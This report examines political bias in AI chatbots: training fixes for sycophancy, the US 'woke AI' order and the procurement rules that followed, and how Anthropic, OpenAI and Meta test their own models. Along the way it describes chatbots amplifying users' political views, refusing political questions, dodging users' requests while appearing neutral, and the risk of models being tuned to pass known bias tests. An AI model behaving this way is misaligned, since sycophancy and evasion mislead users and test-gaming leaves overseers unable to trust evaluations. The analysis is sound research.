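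Shapira and colleagues recommend a penalty too. In the gun-control example, subtracting 0.5 from the agreeing answer's reward would cancel its advantage and keep that answer at 40 percent. Their penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so it doesn't help with questions such as whether abortion should be legal. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they acknowledge that neutrality can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement.

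Gaebler and colleagues' test for sycophancy suits political questions better because the developer doesn't have to decide who is right. It compares the chatbot's answer with new answers to the same question with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changes, the chatbot is adapting to the user. The extra answers and judgements make training more expensive, and a chatbot could pass while giving everyone the same slanted answer.

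To correct that, the researchers gave liberal and conservative arguments separate weights. Raising the conservative weight and lowering the liberal one moved all three models' answers to the right, including on topics left out of training. A higher reward for helpfulness moved some models to the left, so the changes were not fully separate from the models' other behaviour.

The developer still needs to know where neutral is. Gaebler and colleagues asked an AI model whether liberals or conservatives would like each answer better, but AI models have a poor record of predicting what readers will call biased. The method can also create a slant. By changing the two political weights, the researchers moved Gemma and Qwen at least as far left and as far right as any existing model they tested.

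## The US rule against "woke AI" and developers' response

A developer that can steer a chatbot's politics in training might do so for its own reasons or because somebody powerful has complained. The US government, which is also a customer, has been one of those complaining since July 2025.

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) begins with complaints about three unnamed models. One changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

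The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

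The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because a chatbot can lean left without anyone planning it, as a result of the text it learned from or the answers its raters preferred. Such a model would still not be the neutral tool that the same principle requires. The order also sets no threshold for how much measured slant is too much.

### A compulsory complaints channel

The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing documents, such as a model's standing instructions or evaluation results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

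Russell Vought, the White House budget director, filled in the details that December in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes it as an instruction to measure and disclose political bias, but the memo requires less than that. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

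- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, its data or the system around it
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, but it doesn't have to. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) therefore describes the vendors' duties as transparency, documentation and disclosure. An article in Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". However, the memo tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

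The government therefore requires a process for complaints but leaves measuring bias optional. That is an odd choice if partisans sometimes see hostility in balanced text, because the memo gives agencies no method for deciding whether a complaint is right. An agency can still end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Repeating the request with the politics reversed would be an easy first check.

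### Where the rule stands in December 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies. That May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance instructing its staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, had more trouble writing a standard contract clause. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that the March draft named DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not favour. That draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance. The June draft would have required them to ensure it, with no mention of "commercial efforts", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Nobody can promise that for a system that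 composes a new answer each time. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The final clause took effect on 19 October with substantial concessions to the companies. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause also caps what contractors pay for removing a model at 25 percent of the affected order.

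The government also gained the right to run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. They can hardly do that without measuring bias before and after each update, so this term comes closer to requiring measurement than anything in Vought's minimum list.

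The Pentagon has taken a harder line. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days (quoted in R Street Institute, *Tech leader*). A legal commentary, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, objects that nobody has defined "model objectivity". On 20 October the department's head of contracting policy told buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template wording that they can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

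The order and the memo still apply in December 2026. The memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The GSA clause is agency policy for now, and GSA has promised another round of public comment before making it a formal regulation.

### How three developers test their own models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each published results from tests of political bias. Each company described, at least in outline, how its test measures slant, but none reported the slant that Republican and Democratic readers perceive.

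| Developer | What the test scores | Who or what does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a model gives equal help with matching requests from opposite sides | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks using Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| OpenAI | Five kinds of bias in answers to neutral, slanted and emotionally charged questions | GPT-5 |
| Meta | How often a model refuses debated questions or gives a strongly slanted answer | Not explained |

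Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large version of the reversal test. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts include requests for essays, jokes, stories and evaluations of evidence. A grader judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused.

Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and another asks for the same essay for the Republicans. The chatbot gives the first user three paragraphs full of evidence. It gives the second four bullet points and a warning that many people could lose their insurance. The pair fails on even-handedness because one user got much better help. One of the two answers acknowledges an opposing view, and neither is a refusal. The chatbot could pass by writing two full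 essays, either both with a caveat or both without.

In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, Sonnet 4.5 failed about 81 pairs. Its score would be the same whether 78 of those favoured the left or 41 did, though the difference matters a great deal to a partisan.

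The comparison between companies is also rough. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found such instructions can make a noticeable difference, so OpenAI's chatbot might have scored higher in the form people use.

Despite Grok's 96 percent, Americans saw it as the most left-slanted major model in the second round of blind ratings, which took place at about the same time. The two results may come from different versions of Grok, but both could also be right. A chatbot can argue equally well for either side on request and still lean left when someone asks a plain question, such as whether Congress should raise the minimum wage.

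OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking whether it dismissed the user's view, amplified it, stated political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or refused without good reason. The check for amplification would catch some political sycophancy.

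GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models. Charged liberal questions pulled answers away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The worst score that OpenAI reports for o3, an older model, is 0.138, and the company describes bias as infrequent and mild. Yet readers in the blind ratings saw o3's answers as leaning Democratic on 27 of 30 topics. The two scales are not comparable, but the gap shows that a low score from an AI grader is a poor guide to readers' reactions.

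OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

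*The Llama 4 herd*, Meta's 2025 announcement of its Llama 4 models, describes Meta's test in only a few sentences. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 had the worst results of the six models, with a refusal rate of 9 percent.

These comparisons are a year old, and all three companies have released newer models. Anthropic's system cards for its newer models still include a section on political even-handedness.

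### How open the tests are

Stray and colleagues call all three companies' tests proprietary and opaque. They also object that the tests leave out human evaluations and don't rigorously define words such as "balance". Brookings adds that outsiders can't tell whether a developer could game such tests, or whether anyone has audited them. It also notes that OpenAI gave little detail about how it wrote its questions and no way to reproduce the results.

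This seems fair to OpenAI and Meta but too harsh on Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions so that anyone can rerun the test. It is still uncertain whether the grader is reliable. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92 percent of pairs, while people doing a similar task agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. The models may agree because they grade accurately or because they miss the same things.

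Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A developer that trained its chatbot to satisfy such a grader could end up with a chatbot that politely avoids doing what users ask.

### What companies might do instead of being fair

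When perceived slant differs from measured slant, a company can reduce complaints without making its answers fairer, for example by obeying whoever can harm it most. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day a new version named low birth rates.

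Brookings tested whether other companies had made similar changes. Its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a shorter quiz from Pew, asking each question three times in fresh conversations. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test since 2024, though it still scored as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. The researchers found no evidence that the other mainstream chatbots had meaningfully shifted to suit Washington.

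The test was run in the autumn of 2025, before Vought's memo, so it can't rule out later changes. But Stray and colleagues tested models from 2026, and people on the liberal side still approved more of the default answers from every company except xAI, so if the government wanted chatbots to move right, most had not moved far.

The order may have influenced publicity more than training. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic advertised its neutrality as the White House campaign intensified, but the company had been training its models to have traits meant to keep them even-handed since early 2024, well before the order.

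A company might also make its chatbot vague about settled facts. The order's description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and researchers study both. A cautious vendor could decide that summarising that research plainly puts its contract at risk. But the truth-seeking principle gives an agency equal grounds to object to evasive answers. Gemini's answer about Musk and Hitler shows that overcorrection can happen, but it dates from 2024, so the order can't have caused it.

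Bias tests could encourage this kind of hedging too. Anthropic measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views (46 percent for Opus 4.1 and 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5). A developer that tried to raise this figure on every topic would make its model express doubt even where there is little. Anthropic treats the figure as secondary and says it wants several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

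Refusing political questions is even simpler. In the Brookings test, Gemini would not answer the quizzes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Most of the other chatbots that refused at first answered after one or two more requests. Yet Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3 percent of the requests in Anthropic's own test. The quizzes asked for the chatbot's preferences, while most of Anthropic's prompts asked for help with an argument or an analysis. Refusing to help hurts a user much more than refusing to take sides. Anthropic and OpenAI both count refusals against a model in their own tests, which discourages refusals to help.

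Personalisation would please more people than silence, and the order allows some of it, because a developer may include partisan judgements that the user has prompted. That exception makes sense for someone who asks for a speech in favour of gun control. It is less clear whether the exception covers a chatbot that guesses a user's party from earlier conversations and changes its emphasis without being asked. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory did this only slightly on average. OpenAI's test penalises answers that amplify a user's stance, but it uses single questions written by the company, so it would miss any effect of memory.

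### Chatbots for one side, and a boycott

A company can also choose to appeal to only one side. Gab, a conservative social network, offers a chatbot called Arya. Brookings found it the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both quizzes. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions and garbled simple phrases such as "strongly agree".

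Truth Search, from Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, and some of the articles had little to do with the question. But its answers to both quizzes put it on the left, probably because it runs on Perplexity, a general-purpose search tool. A Republican who judged it by its brand and sources might well think it fair or friendly to their side.

For a large company, picking a side looks like poor business. Participants in PARETO approved of balanced answers almost as much as arguments for their own side, and instructing a model to be neutral made Republicans modestly more interested in using it. A small company like Gab needs only a few committed users, so these results may not deter it.

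Organised pressure comes from the left as well. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* mentions "QuitGPT", a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison call it a "nascent" movement among left-wing organisers and link it to political donations by AI companies and their executives. Its size is unclear. The complaint is about where the company's money goes rather than what ChatGPT writes, so even perfectly balanced answers would not address it. In the formula, it belongs to c, the reader's beliefs about the source.

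### Government pressure or a fair condition of sale?

Critics fear that officials will use contracts to dictate what chatbots write about politics. Brookings describes pressure to make chatbots lean conservative to please the administration as an alarming development that would undermine trust. The order's wording gives the critics' fear some support. Its neutrality principle applies to any partisan judgement, but the order's three opening examples and the only dogma it names all come from the left. A vendor could reasonably conclude that left-leaning answers put its business at more risk than right-leaning ones. The GSA can also suspend a model at any time, using tests of its own choice, which makes the fear more practical.

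The order's supporters can answer that the government may choose what it buys, like any customer. The order states that Washington should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and Vought's memo omits the words "such as DEI" when it restates the neutrality principle. Supporters can also argue that the complaint is not simply partisan, since many audits find a lean to the left and Democrats saw one too in the blind ratings.

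The rule's effects depend largely on how agencies apply it. A version of the paired test would help to check whether an agency that suspends a chatbot for volunteering a left-wing opinion on policing would also suspend one for volunteering a right-wing opinion. Outsiders could make that comparison if agencies published the complaints they receive and their decision on each. The rule might also affect the chatbots the public uses if a company sells the same model to the government and the public. But standing instructions can differ between customers, so a vendor could adjust only the government's version.

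### What might persuade a partisan who distrusts the company

A good score on a company's own test should not persuade a suspicious reader much, because a company with a biased chatbot would want to publish a good score too. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a chatbot is fair, and expects the company to announce a good score 95 percent of the time if it is fair and 80 percent of the time if it is not. The announcement then raises the 30 percent only to 34. If a conservative group writes the test instead, and the Republican expects a fair chatbot to pass 80 percent of the time and a biased one 20 percent, a pass raises the 30 percent to 63. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that who runs the test matters more than how high the score is.

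A company could invite its critics on each side to write prompts, then publish every answer its model gives. Readers could check the issues they care about instead of relying on an average score. Some prompts would need to stay secret until after the test, because a developer can train a model to do well on prompts it has already seen.

The companies' unflattering results are also more credible than their favourable ones, because a company with something to hide would have been tempted to leave them out. Anthropic reported that two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and OpenAI reported that charged liberal questions influenced its models more than charged conservative ones did. Publishing the direction of each failure would be more convincing still, since a conservative wants to know whether the failed pairs mostly favoured liberals.

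The most useful addition would be blind ratings from people on both sides, reported separately for each side, as in PARETO. A Republican could then see how other Republicans judged the answers. Dated records of changes to a chatbot's standing instructions would help with the separate suspicion that an owner can alter its politics overnight, as Musk did.
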